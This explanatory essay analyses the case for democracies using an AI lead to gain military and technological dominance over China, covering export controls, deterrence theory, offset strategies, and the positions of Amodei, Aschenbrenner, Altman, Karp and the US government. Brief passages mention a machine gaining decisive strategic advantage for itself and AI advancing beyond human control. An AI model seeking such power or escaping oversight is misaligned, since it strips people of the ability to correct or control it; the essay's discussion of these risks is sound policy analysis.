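# Arguments for using AI to gain military and technological dominance over authoritarian powers

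## What is the argument, and what does it rest on?

Some American officials, military strategists and AI developers argue that democracies, led by the United States, should build the most capable artificial intelligence first and then stay ahead of authoritarian states, above all China. They expect this lead to bring military superiority, but differ on its purpose. Some want it to prevent a war or, failing that, to win one. Others also hope to weaken authoritarian governments' hold on power, or to gain time to make AI safe before competition from a rival forces them to move faster.

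Advocates seldom write the whole argument out in order. Put in order, it has six steps:

1. Powerful AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds leading human experts in most intellectual work, will arrive soon.
2. One side can gain a lead in it and keep that lead. (A lead is the time a rival would need to match what the leader can do now.)
3. The lead turns into military superiority.
4. Military superiority deters rivals, contains them or compels them to change course.
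5. Pressure, inducements and free information change the politics of authoritarian states.
6. The lead buys time to make AI safe.

The first four steps make up the military case, and each depends on the one before it. If powerful AI is decades off, or if every lead disappears within weeks, a lead will be of little military use. Steps 5 and 6 are separate claims, and an advocate can drop either without affecting the other steps. Step 6 doesn't depend on steps 3 and 4, since a lead with no military use would still give its holder time to slow down and test.

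The people who make the case split along these lines. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, accepts steps 1 to 4 and step 6 in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wants a "healthy lead" so that the United States could, for example, pause for six months at the most dangerous moment. But the bargain he would offer China rules out step 5, because it includes a guarantee of "noninterference in their affairs" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025).

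Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, does want step 5. His "entente strategy", set out in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), combines military pressure with shared benefits to spread democracy. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (2025) reports no known earlier publication of the idea, although the blocking of chip sales had already begun. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argues for steps 1 to 4 and step 6 but is vaguer about step 5. The company hopes that American models will make repression harder, but the paper offers no plan for changing any country's government.

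### Chips, models and the two competitors

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train one by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips, and they need more chips to run the finished model for customers. "Compute" usually means the chips and computing capacity used for both training and running models.

Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to named countries. They are the main tool for step 2 because chips are easier to restrict than ideas, which spread, or researchers, who change jobs. Chips are physical objects, and only a few firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands can make advanced ones or the equipment needed to produce them. A government that controls those sales can hope to hold a rival back. One way around the controls is distillation,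 in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one to copy some of its abilities with less compute.

How much export controls can achieve depends on how much of AI progress comes from compute, and two of the argument's advocates disagree about that. Anthropic attributes most of the past gains to using more compute, and adds that developers also need compute to discover better algorithms. Aschenbrenner credits algorithms with at least half of the progress, and he warned in 2024 that Chinese spies could easily steal them from American laboratories. If he is right, export controls protect only part of the lead, and security inside the laboratories has to protect the rest.

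The contest has two main sides because frontier AI is so expensive. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) expect that only rich states that control AI laboratories, data centres and chip plants will be able to afford to build the most advanced systems. That describes the United States with its allies, and possibly China. Anthropic says China is the only other country with well-funded, highly skilled laboratories working at the frontier, and that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so it also has a commercial stake in the controls. China is also the largest authoritarian state, which is why the advocates discuss it so much more than Russia. Aschenbrenner mentions North Korea and Iran mostly as states that might steal a finished model.

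### Deterring, containing, compelling

Step 4 bundles together three aims that call for very different amounts of power.

Strategists distinguish two ways to deter an attack. Deterrence by denial makes the attack look unlikely to succeed, while deterrence by punishment threatens to make the attacker regret it. The political scientist Karl Mueller uses both categories in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania, and adds a gentler method, reassurance and reward. Nuclear deterrence works by punishment. Katzke and Futerman write that the United States might win an all-out war with China but still be unwilling to lose a major city in the process.

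Compellence, a term the economist Thomas Schelling coined in the 1960s, means using threats to make another state change what it is already doing. It is generally harder than deterrence. A government can give in to a deterrent threat by not attacking, and can claim it never meant to, but to give in to a compellent threat it has to make a visible concession and trust that no further demand will follow.

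Under containment, the stronger side keeps its rival from growing or extending its reach, but does not require it to surrender. Export controls are one form of containment.

Advocates shift between the three. In the better of the two futures that Anthropic imagines for 2028, America's AI advantage is "a powerful deterrent to aggression", but it also gives Washington leverage over Beijing on trade and AI governance, which goes beyond deterrence. At the extreme, Amadori and colleagues describe a state that uses its advantage to shut down every other AI programme, by threat or by force. A lead big enough to deter China from going to war might be far too small to make it give up AI, so evidence that superiority deters doesn't show that it can compel.

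### Where the argument comes from

Steps 3 and 4 are much older than modern AI. Since the 1950s American planners have tried to make up for smaller forces with better technology. They call this an offset strategy, which *Can America Maintain Its Military-Technology Edge?* (2014), from the think tank CNAS, describes as a way for one force to overcome or mitigate another's advantages. The Eisenhower administration used America's nuclear arsenal to offset the Soviet Union's far larger conventional forces. That advantage did not last, and by the mid-1970s the Soviets were approaching nuclear parity, according to *Hagel's 'Third Offset Strategy' Key to Maintaining U.S. Military Supremacy* in World Politics Review.

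Defense Secretary Harold Brown and his deputy William Perry answered with precision-guided munitions, stealth aircraft and better surveillance. These matured in the 1980s, in time for the Gulf War of 1991, and The Diplomat's *A Tale of Two Offset Strategies* (2014) treats them as the basis of American superiority after the Cold War. In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a third offset, which leaned towards robotics. NDU Press (2018) credits the idea to his deputy, Robert Work. The following year Work told an audience in London that the old "margin of technological superiority" was wearing away (Cronk, *Work Calls for Third Offset Strategy to Bolster Future of Warfighting*, 2015). He wanted the third offset to deter war, on the reasoning that a great power would not start a conventional war it expected to lose.

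The AI version of the argument still relies on the Gulf War. Aschenbrenner uses the war to show how much a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology matters, since the American-led coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a ground war of 100 hours. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could matter as much. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Work himself, according to Brookings' *Technology and the third offset foster innovation*, pointed out that America had enjoyed its conventional advantage over small regional powers. Anyone defending step 4 has to show that such an advantage would carry over to a state like China.

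The boldest form of steps 2 and 3 has a separate origin in philosophy. Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014), published a few months before Hagel's speech. He used it for a level of "technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines it more operationally, as having an effective countermeasure to every possible move by one's opponents. Bostrom worried, among other things, that a machine might improve itself until it held this power itself. Writers on strategy have since applied the term to states instead of machines, assuming that the state can control the machine. Amadori and colleagues identify that assumption as the point on which believers in dominance disagree with those who expect people to lose control of such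 systems altogether.

Congress brought AI into the official version of the argument when it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defence bill for 2019. Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work was vice chair. The commission approved its final report in March 2021, as Defense One reported in *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds*. In the final report's executive summary, the commissioners warned that America's technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War, and that China could overtake it in AI within a decade. They urged the armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025, and wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, with allied export controls on chipmaking equipment.

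*The Final Report* argues for a lead in AI without relying on step 1 or on any machine that could replace a leading scientist. The AI it discusses is used for drones, cyberattacks, intelligence analysis and disinformation. The report also doesn't treat step 3 as automatic. Its chapter on warfare warns that even with the right technology, American forces would be at a disadvantage if they failed to adopt the right concepts and operations for using it.

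In October 2022 the US Commerce Department imposed the first broad controls on the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. From then on, strategists were predicting step 2 and the government was trying to bring it about. The second Trump administration has since included step 3 in its National Security Strategy, writing that AI "will decide the future of military power" (quoted in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*).

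### How far off is step 1?

Step 1 was a forecast when Aschenbrenner and Amodei wrote in 2024, and readers could reasonably treat it as speculation. That is harder to do in late 2026. AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers. At Anthropic the share had reached 90 percent by January, including code for the company's own AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In April Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview, a model that finds software flaws and chains them into an attack without human direction. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Stronger models have followed. The evaluation group METR, whose figures Amadori and colleagues cite, found that models could handle software tasks of about 15 minutes in February 2025, and that this length was doubling every seven months. That trend would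 give a little over two hours by now, but the best models often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. People can still dispute whether this amounts to "most intellectual work", but the dispute is now about which work AI cannot yet do.

AI capability in a laboratory does not automatically become national power. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) expect AI to sort nations into stronger and weaker ones, but perhaps more slowly than enthusiasts think, because the gains come from applying AI to thousands of separate tasks in business, government and the military. Progress on step 1 therefore doesn't settle whether steps 2 and 3 will follow.

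### How the steps depend on one another

Each of the first four steps depends on the one before, so doubts about them compound. If, for illustration, someone gives each step an 80 percent chance of holding when the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. At 60 percent each, it is about 13 percent. Someone can therefore think each step will probably hold if the earlier ones do, and still think the military case will probably fail.

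Links 2 and 3 are the hardest to establish. One argument for them relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Amadori and colleagues explain that if this happens, the side with the better AI also improves faster, so even a small lead grows until nobody can close it. Anthropic relies on a milder version of this argument. It rejects the idea of a race with a finish line, but it expects an advantage in compute to compound into better algorithms and then into a durable lead.

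Katzke and Futerman name two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The jump in military capability has to be extremely fast, because other states could build their own systems and keep up with a gradual rise. It also has to defeat nuclear deterrence. There are serious doubts about both. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that AI may advance through many small levels, none of which gives a decisive advantage over a rival one level below. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to find and destroy nuclear submarines and mobile launchers before they can fire, but the political scientist James Fearon, writing in the RAND and Pennsylvania collection, thinks that no AI could reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power or shield a country from that power's missiles.

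Advocates can answer that the chain is worth acting on even if it is unlikely to hold. If there is a modest chance that the first state with superintelligence could dominate all others, then no state can safely let a rival build it first, and a 13 percent risk of subjugation is more than most governments would tolerate. This is probably the best reason to take the military case seriously while doubting several of its steps. But any state can follow the same four steps, including China. Katzke and Futerman think a nuclear-armed rival that did so might risk a limited attack on American data centres or chip plants before the United States could finish building superintelligence. Other strategists have built this expectation into a theory of mutual sabotage called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

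## What do Anthropic and its chief executive propose?

Between October 2024 and June 2026, Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published five texts on using AI to gain a lead over authoritarian powers. All five call for keeping advanced chips away from authoritarian rivals, but they differ on what the lead is for and on what should happen to authoritarian governments once democracies have it. The terms offered to the side that falls behind matter because a nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose everything may strike first.

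### The entente strategy, October 2024

Most of Amodei's 2024 essay concerns medicine, mental health and poverty, where he expects AI to do good more or less by its nature. In politics, he sees "no strong reason" to believe that AI will favour democracy or peace, and some reason to fear the opposite, since autocrats rely on propaganda and surveillance and AI improves both. He writes that the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". He also recalls that American policymakers once wrongly believed trade would make China more liberal, and that many people thought the internet would weaken dictators, when it may have helped them.

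Amodei's "current guess" at a remedy is the entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, build larger models quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' purchases of chips and chipmaking equipment. He wants the coalition to have a "clear advantage" and says even a temporary one would help, but he doesn't say how long it should last.

The coalition would then use "robust military superiority" as a stick and, as a carrot, offer a share in what powerful AI produces to any country that supports its efforts to promote democracy. He compares this to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower announced in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that would use it peacefully. As more countries accepted, the holdouts would become more isolated, until even the coalition's worst adversaries would be better off accepting too. They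 would give up competing with democracies in exchange for the benefits, and would avoid fighting a stronger opponent.

This offer is compellence with a reward attached, and its demand is vague. "Competing" might cover frontier AI laboratories, the size of an army, or claims on a neighbour's territory, and a government can't weigh the offer without knowing which of these it must give up. If China took the same bargain as everyone else, the Chinese Communist Party would also be agreeing to support a campaign against one-party rule. Aschenbrenner avoids this problem by promising noninterference, while Amodei leaves it unresolved.

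Amodei hopes that, if everything goes well, the result will be an "eternal 1991", named after the year the Soviet Union broke up. Democracies would keep the upper hand for good, and Francis Fukuyama's prediction of a final victory for liberal democracy would come true. Amodei says this would be very difficult and would require close cooperation between AI companies and governments, as well as "extraordinarily wise decisions" about how to balance threats and rewards.

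The second stage of the plan takes place inside authoritarian countries. Amodei doubts that AI inherently favours democracy, but he thinks it may do so everywhere once democracies control the most powerful systems. Democratic governments could use better AI to counter autocrats' propaganda and to open channels of information that censors can't block. He also expects that people would be less drawn to authoritarian leaders if they were richer, healthier and better educated. He imagines dissidents carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped to topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. He again warns that the fight would be long and that victory is not assured.

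This second stage makes the bargain harder to strike. An autocrat can read the plan, and if accepting the benefits means letting in tools that will weaken his control of the country, he has a good reason to refuse them.

Amodei took the name "entente" from RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the government. In a footnote he says it is the title of a forthcoming RAND paper that lays out roughly the same strategy. RAND does not appear to have released a paper under that title, though it may have published the ideas under another. Its publications since then go in other directions. Mazarr and Agachi compare six archetypal national strategies for AI and look for first steps that would make sense under any of them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose nearly the opposite of an entente.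 (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly what Amodei calls powerful AI.) They want the United States to become resilient enough to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes, and they say outright that this is not a strategy for winning the race.

The physicist Max Tegmark attacked the strategy soon after Amodei published it. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he attributes the word "entente" to both Amodei and RAND, and reports that others privately call the idea "hegemony" or "crush China". He thinks the strategy would damage American security because only the machines would win an AI race.

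### Two worlds, divided by chips

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched one of OpenAI's best at the time. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by about 17 percent, and people asked whether export controls had failed. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that the controls now mattered more. He wrote that training gets cheaper every year, but developers spend the savings on smarter models, so their demand for chips keeps growing. In his view, DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with the usual decline. He expected AI better than almost all people at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and thought it would still need millions of chips.

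He then argued that if China obtains millions of chips, the world will be bipolar, with powerful AI on both sides. Otherwise, it will be unipolar for at least a while, and the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one by using AI to build better AI. In his view, only well-enforced export controls can prevent the bipolar outcome. He wanted them to cover the H20 as well, a weaker Nvidia chip that American companies could still sell to China.

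Amodei objects to a bipolar world because he doesn't expect two equal powers to stay equal. He thinks China could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses of AI than the United States would, and that its industrial base could then give it a commanding lead in "everything". He gives no evidence for the first claim, though the case for controls depends heavily on it. If two sides with similar AI could deter each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons, parity would be unpleasant but tolerable.

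Amodei also gives the lead a narrower purpose than he did three months before. He writes in a footnote that the goal is to keep China and other authoritarian countries from "gaining military dominance", and that everyone should be able to enjoy AI's benefits in science, medicine and quality of life. The entente strategy offered those benefits in return for cooperation. Here he attaches no condition to them and proposes no change to how China is governed.

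In an interview for ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider reminded Amodei that he and others worried about AI safety had warned against racing for years, and asked how he had come to support export controls. Amodei answered that the two positions "aren't really opposed". He was still concerned about a race, specifically one in which the United States and China are equally matched. On that view, a bigger gap makes the race less dangerous, an argument he developed a year later.

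### Containing autocracies and disrupting them from inside

By January 2026, however, President Trump was easing the ban on chip exports so that Nvidia could sell its H200 processors to China. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reported that Amodei, speaking at Davos, compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Six days later he published a 38-page essay on the dangers of powerful AI, which he had shared with Axios in advance.

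*The Adolescence of Technology* describes a larger threat. Amodei points out that dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to what those people will do. AI could remove those limits. Autonomous drones could follow every citizen, while other systems could read all private messages and identify the disloyal before they organised. He therefore no longer thinks a balance of power between countries would be enough. Several states might have equally good AI, so that none could conquer another, but each could still permanently repress its own population, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Preventing military dominance, the goal of a year earlier, would not prevent this domestic repression.

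Amodei's first defence is not to sell chips, chipmaking tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party. His second is to arm democracies with AI, which he says is why Anthropic supplies the defence and intelligence agencies of the United States and its allies. He wants those agencies to be able to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He argues that a coalition that achieved "predominance" in powerful AI could also contain autocracies and limit their abuses. He also wants limits on what democracies may do with AI at home, and he proposes an international taboo under which some uses of AI, such as large-scale surveillance with powerful systems, might count as crimes against humanity.

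He also raises, without quite adopting it, the more radical possibility that people won't be able to accept autocracy once powerful AI exists, much as feudalism became unworkable after the industrial revolution.

None of these defences offers an autocrat anything for changing course, as his 2024 proposal did. His method of changing authoritarian states is also harsher. In 2024 he wanted to give dissidents information and leave the rest to them. Now he wants intelligence services to weaken the regimes directly, though he doesn't say whether that means exposing a surveillance programme, sabotaging it, or something more. Disruption also works against containment. A contained government can settle for survival within its borders, but one that believes foreign agencies are using AI to undermine it at home has less to gain from restraint abroad.

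This is the first of the texts to specify how long the lead could last. Denying chips to autocracies could slow them by "a few years", and a footnote adds that a longer delay isn't possible because they will eventually build their own. Democracies could use part of that time to build AI more carefully. A few years is much shorter than an "eternal 1991", but Amodei has not ruled out a permanent lead. He thinks recursive self-improvement could give the leader a runaway advantage and that the decisive period will probably fall within those same few years, so a short lead then might determine who stays ahead for much longer.

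Amodei has little faith in an agreement to stop developing AI. He writes that if every company in the democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that nobody has a way to enforce a halt. He makes an exception for an agreement on biological weapons, since dictators don't want bioterrorism either.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In May 2026 Anthropic published its own paper, which gives the most exact figure for the lead. The company believes that if the United States and its allies act soon, they may be able to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier models by 2028. It said the American lead was then "at least several months", but called such estimates uncertain. The paper describes one future in which policymakers act on its advice and another in which they don't.

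| | Democracies far ahead | China close behind |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best models | 12 to 24 months, and growing | A few months |
| China's access to American chips | Well-funded enforcement increasingly frustrates smuggling and the use of data centres abroad | Chinese developers buy chips under licence, smuggle them or rent them abroad |
| Use of AI at home | American industry adopts powerful AI and grows at an unprecedented rate | China puts slightly weaker models to use faster, in its economy and its armed forces |
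| Sales to other countries | Chinese firms compete only in a narrow group of autocracies | Cheap Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
| Hacking | Better defences make it harder for Chinese hackers to enter and stay | Chinese military hackers gain further access to infrastructure in most countries |

The first row raises a difficulty for Anthropic, because a gap of a few months in 2028 is about the same as the gap it reports for 2026. The introduction warns that China might overtake America, but this never happens in the scenario. And if progress is speeding up, as Anthropic believes, a lag of a few months in 2028 would leave China further behind in ability than the same lag does now. The difference from 2026 would be in how dangerous the models are and how widely each side uses them. Anthropic accepts that wider adoption could outweigh having slightly weaker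 models. So part of the problem in the second future is that democracies adopt AI slowly, which export controls cannot fix.

Anthropic proposes three kinds of policy. The first is to close the gaps in export controls. Amodei was fairly relaxed about these gaps in his essay on DeepSeek, because he thought the government was closing them and that smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. Sixteen months later, Anthropic called China's evasion "an open secret". Federal prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies were also reportedly training models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres, which is legal because American law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use.

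The second policy is to stop distillation. The tone has hardened here too. In January 2025 Amodei took no position on reports that Chinese developers had copied Western models this way, and described DeepSeek's staff as smart, curious researchers. Anthropic now calls the practice "systematic industrial espionage". It suggests that Congress make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and that American laboratories share what they know about these attacks with one another and with the government.

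The third policy is to promote exports of American AI to everyone except China. This is compatible with Amodei's January essay, in which he mocked the idea that "spreading our tech stack around the world" lets America win, because he was criticizing the sale of chips to China.

The paper is gentler about authoritarian states than either of Amodei's longer essays. It has no plan to promote democracy abroad and doesn't mention disrupting autocracies from inside. Anthropic hopes for peaceful relations with China and wants democracies to write the "rules and norms" for AI. It also supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks these will go best if America is well ahead. It adds that a lead is a prerequisite for "favorable terms" with authoritarian states, but doesn't define these terms. They could mean a trade deal or an arms treaty that freezes China's AI programme, and a lead that secures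 one might not help secure the other.

The milder language may reflect the paper's intended readers more than any change of mind. Anthropic wrote the paper to persuade policymakers in Washington. It praises members of Congress and the Trump administration for their work on export controls and on selling American AI abroad, and an administration with those priorities may have little interest in a campaign for democracy. A month later, Amodei wrote about containment again under his own name.

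### A coalition with terms of membership

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), returns to the coalition, though without the word "entente". He sets no target for the size of the lead. He does suggest that a country three years behind in AI might fare like medieval swordsmen against marines of the Second World War, so he evidently thinks a lead of that size would be overwhelming. What is new is a fairly full account of what members would do for one another and what they would have to accept:

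- They share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves, and together deny both to adversaries.
- They coordinate their rules on the risks of AI, so that companies face compatible safety standards and police and intelligence agencies can track misuse across borders.
- They spread the benefits, for instance by harmonising the approval of new medicines that AI helps to develop.
- They defend one another with AI and against it, and make sure that the coalition produces enough drones, cyberdefences and secure computing capacity.
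- They reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it.
- They cooperate on economic policy if AI destroys jobs, since an employment crisis in one country can spread to others.

For the first item he endorses two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, and asks allied governments to consider similar measures.

The coalition would begin with democracies and then admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet its standards. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. A country would earn its share of the benefits largely by what it does with AI, whereas under the earlier entente strategy it earned its share by supporting the promotion of democracy. Amodei doesn't list elections as a condition. He would like the world's most powerful nations to be democracies, "or at least" for strong protections against AI-driven repression to exist.

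In practice, a country would need many of the institutions of a democracy to provide those protections. Amodei models them on safeguards he proposes for the United States, including a ban on using fully autonomous weapons domestically and a right for anyone facing government action to use AI as capable as the government's own. Autonomous weapons would also have to respond to court orders and legislation. A mildly authoritarian state with working courts might manage this, but it is hard to see how the Chinese Communist Party could, since China's courts answer to the Party. Amodei was still urging the United States to adopt these safeguards when he wrote, so the coalition's strongest member would not yet have met the standard either. He doesn't say who would judge whether a country qualifies, how inspectors would check, or what would happen to a member that stopped meeting the standard.

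Ideally, he writes, the whole world would join. If it doesn't, the coalition would still leave democracies best placed to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stay committed to repression. This restores the incentive that was missing in January, and it makes the offer to China clearer than the one in 2024, because China would know roughly what it had to change. But admitting China would weaken the coalition's means of enforcing the terms. If China joined, the rule on sharing would entitle it to the chips the coalition had been withholding, and a later government in Beijing could keep them but drop the safeguards. Something similar happened with the peaceful nuclear trade that Amodei took as his model in 2024. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, using heavy water from the United States.

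## How do other developers, strategists and the US government make the case?

Unlike most other advocates of an American lead, Amodei wants authoritarian governments to change how they rule. The others disagree about what the lead is for. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be a weapon that nothing else can offset. The White House and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman care more about whose chips and models the rest of the world will use. Alex Karp, whose company Palantir sells software to the US military, thinks the armed forces should already be using far more AI, and the Pentagon now agrees.

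### Why a lead of months might be enough

Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, later founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University. In Situational Awareness, he thinks a country that falls behind in a technology such as stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can make up for it elsewhere, but that nothing could make up for falling behind in superintelligence, because it would speed up research on every kind of weapon at once. With billions of automated scientists, military technology might advance as far in under a decade as it did in the twentieth century.

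That rate explains his figures. If a century of progress takes ten years, a lead of two or three years equals 20 or 30 years at the old pace, about the gap he sees between the two sides in the Gulf War. At that rate, a three-month lead equals only two and a half years, which wouldn't usually decide a war. So he needs a second argument for his claim that "mere months" could be enough. Those months might separate AI with roughly human ability from AI that far exceeds it, and the better system might win before anyone had built new weapons, for example by hacking into the enemy's forces and shutting them down. This argument is more speculative because it requires both a sudden jump in ability and an enemy whose forces depend on networks the AI can reach.

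Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know what China's leaders intend. Like Amodei, he fears that AI could keep a dictator in power for good. He writes that he values freedom because he doesn't know which values are right, and free societies can correct their mistakes. That is also a reason to worry about any government with such power, and he concedes that whoever holds it will struggle not to use it.

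He has little hope for a treaty. Arms control was stable in the 1980s, he argues, because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a state could win by cheating for a few months. He therefore proposes that the United States negotiate only once it is clear that it will win. It would then offer its adversaries noninterference and a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in return for accepting safety norms and limits on the spread of the technology. His model is the nuclear nonproliferation regime, which he says ultimately rests on American military power.

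Noninterference would therefore have a large exception, because China could keep its one-party government but presumably not its own superintelligence programme. In an interview that Dubach (2026) quotes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Aschenbrenner said the contest would decide "whether liberal democracy survives, whether the CCP survives". A Chinese leader who had read both statements might wonder how long the guarantee would last. The timing is also a problem, because China would have most reason to attack just as America's victory became certain. Aschenbrenner recognises this danger and hopes his offer would head off "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage Western AI, but he also expects the early incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous".

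### Winning customers and allies

Altman made his case in the Washington Post in July 2024, a month after Aschenbrenner's essays came out. He called control of AI the "urgent question of our time" and described a choice between "democratic AI" and "authoritarian AI", as Ma reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'* (2024). He wanted a US-led global coalition, and complained in Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) that he didn't see "the level of seriousness that this warrants".

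The Decoder, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future*, summarised Altman's four requests: stronger security, more physical infrastructure, a coherent trade policy for AI, and new models for global norms. OpenAI sells access to frontier models and needs enormous data centres to run them, so it stood to gain from most of these. GZERO Media, in *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, found the argument familiar but the proposals more detailed than before, with an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself.

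In practice, the word "democratic" has referred more to AI's suppliers than to their customers. In May 2025 OpenAI started a programme to help other countries build data centres for what it called democratic AI. The programme's first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. A year earlier, Aschenbrenner had warned against building computing clusters "in dictatorships that offer easy money".

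By July 2026 Altman was arguing that no single country should dominate AI. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that he proposed a "US-led international forum" to set standards, assess risks and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Countries would qualify based on their conduct rather than on whether they hold elections, so China might in principle qualify. But the United States would lead the forum and presumably have a large say in who gets the technology.

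Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes Altman as trying to take both sides in a dispute among developers that summer. Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on China. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted to give everyone "personal superintelligence" so that a handful of companies and governments could not control the future, an argument that counts against dominance by anyone, including the United States. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI labs signed a petition asking the US government to create international tools for slowing AI down if it begins to advance beyond human control.

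The government's case resembles Altman's from 2024, with more emphasis on winning. Three days into his second term, President Trump made it official policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" in the executive order *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The stated purposes of this dominance are human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order doesn't define dominance or mention China, and its definition of AI, taken from a statute, is broad enough to cover ordinary prediction software.

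Six months later, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). In its introduction, the officials Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio write that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and enjoy broad economic and military benefits. This is an argument about market share, and it could hold even if nobody built superintelligence. Countries whose companies and ministries run on American chips and models would find it expensive to switch. By the same reasoning, the United States could have the best model and still fail to set global standards if most other countries preferred China's models.

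In the diplomacy chapter of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025), the administration offers to export American hardware, models and software to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". Deals must meet American security requirements, but unlike Amodei's proposed coalition, the plan sets no conditions on how members treat their own citizens. Washington also expects allies to adopt its export controls. The plan's most explicit threat is to use secondary tariffs against allies that sell China what American companies may not.

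To deny adversaries advanced AI technology, the administration wants new controls on the components of chipmaking machines and is exploring ways to verify where advanced chips are. It also encourages developers to publish open-weight models because these could become global standards. Anyone can download and modify these models, including Chinese developers and the Chinese army, so publishing them gives China some of the technology the controls are meant to withhold.

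The administration has since eased its ban on selling advanced chips to China, and Sacks has defended limited sales, arguing that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. This applies the argument about market share to the main rival, and it is hard to reconcile with the plan, in which the administration calls denying compute to adversaries a matter of national security.

People who put frontier innovation first assume that breakthroughs will compound and be hard to copy, while those who put exports first often assume the opposite, according to Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. A government that doesn't know which is right has good reason to do some of each. But selling chips to China is a poor hedge, because the chips that keep a Chinese developer dependent also help it catch up.

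### Putting today's AI into the armed forces

Karp's case does not depend on a forecast about superintelligence. He and Nicholas Zamiska, another Palantir executive, published *The Technological Republic* in February 2025. In *The Technological Republic, in brief*, Palantir's summary of the book, they begin by arguing that Silicon Valley owes the United States a "moral debt" for its rise, so its best engineers have a duty to help defend the country.

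Review of Democracy's *America's Discontent with Democracy* (2025) describes Karp and Zamiska's complaint that an earlier generation built atomic bombs and missiles for the government, whereas today's most capable engineers make apps for sharing photos and ordering food, and are reluctant to work with the military. Karp and Zamiska want them to build software for fighting wars instead. National purpose matters to their argument because a democracy can't easily order engineers to build weapons, so engineers have to want to. According to Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, Karp and Zamiska also call for a new Manhattan Project and urge America to hurry because its rivals are racing ahead in AI. The Action Plan, published five months after their book, says America leads in models and computing hardware, and gives that lead as a reason to hurry too.

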